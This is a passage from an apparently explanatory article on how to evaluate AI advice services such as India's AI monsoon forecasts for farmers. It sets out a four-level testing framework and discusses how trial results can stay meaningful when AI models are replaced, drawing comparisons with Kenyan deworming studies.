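In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts based on AI weather models to about 38 million farmers. In later telephone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. These answers show some interest in the forecasts but don't measure their effect, because farmers also respond to clouds, neighbours and radio bulletins. In the UK chatbot trial, most people in the hobby group also reported following advice. If the ministry adds new districts in random order, similar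 to the nearly random order the Kenyan charity used for its schools, the districts still waiting can serve as a control group.

### Evaluating AI services in stages

Randomised trials are expensive, and there are cheaper ways to find out whether a chatbot gives wrong answers. The Agency Fund, which supports digital services in poorer countries, and the Center for Global Development, a research institute, therefore recommend evaluating AI services at four levels. The last column gives examples for a monsoon service.

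| Level | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI give good answers? | Compare its forecasts with past monsoons |
| Product | Do people use the service? | Count how many farmers open and understand the messages |
| User | Does it change what people think or do? | Compare the planting plans of farmers with and without it |
| Impact | Does it improve their lives? | Compare incomes in a randomised trial |

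Testing in this order saves money because a service that fails at one level is unlikely to succeed at the next, though passing is only weak evidence that it will. The Nairobi assistant, for example, gave mostly good advice and improved clinicians' notes, but two large studies found no clear change in patients' health. Developers can repeat the early tests after every update, but they can rarely afford to repeat the impact trial.

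### When the model is gone before the results arrive

A deworming pill given today can contain the same drug as one given in 1998, but an AI model may be unavailable within a year or two. Evaluators of AI advice therefore have to decide what a long-term finding would be about.

A trial of AI advice could test one version of the model. Researchers would then have to keep that version unchanged throughout, and their detailed results might describe a product that is no longer sold. A trial could instead test a service, including whatever updates its provider makes. This suits a government that is buying a subscription, but the result would be an average over several models and would not show whether the latest update was harmful.

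A finding could also be about the advice itself. If a trial shows that farmers gain from knowing when the monsoon will arrive, the result should still apply when another model produces equally accurate forecasts. For a chatbot, researchers could ask the new model the trial's questions and count how often it gives the same recommendation as the old one. Agreement would have to be very high. If the old advice led to good outcomes for 6 more people in every 100, and the new model gives different advice to 10 in every 100, bad outcomes for all 10 could cancel the whole gain. Researchers could then run a smaller trial on only the questions where the models disagree.

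Another approach is to compare each new version with the old one on an early measure, such as school attendance, and use that to predict the long-term effect, but this can mislead. In Kenya, it would have predicted larger income gains for women, because deworming increased schooling more among girls than boys. The estimated gains in adult earnings and consumption were instead larger for men, perhaps because women had fewer chances to use their education.

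Long follow-up can be worthwhile even after a model is no longer in use. Advice about which subject to study or whether to leave a job can affect someone for decades, even if they consulted the adviser only once. The control group will probably get a similar adviser later, as the Kenyan control schools got the drugs in 2001. The comparison then measures the effect of getting the advice earlier, which may be much smaller than the effect of getting it at all. Researchers can make that comparison in twenty years if they keep a record of who was in each group and how to reach them.
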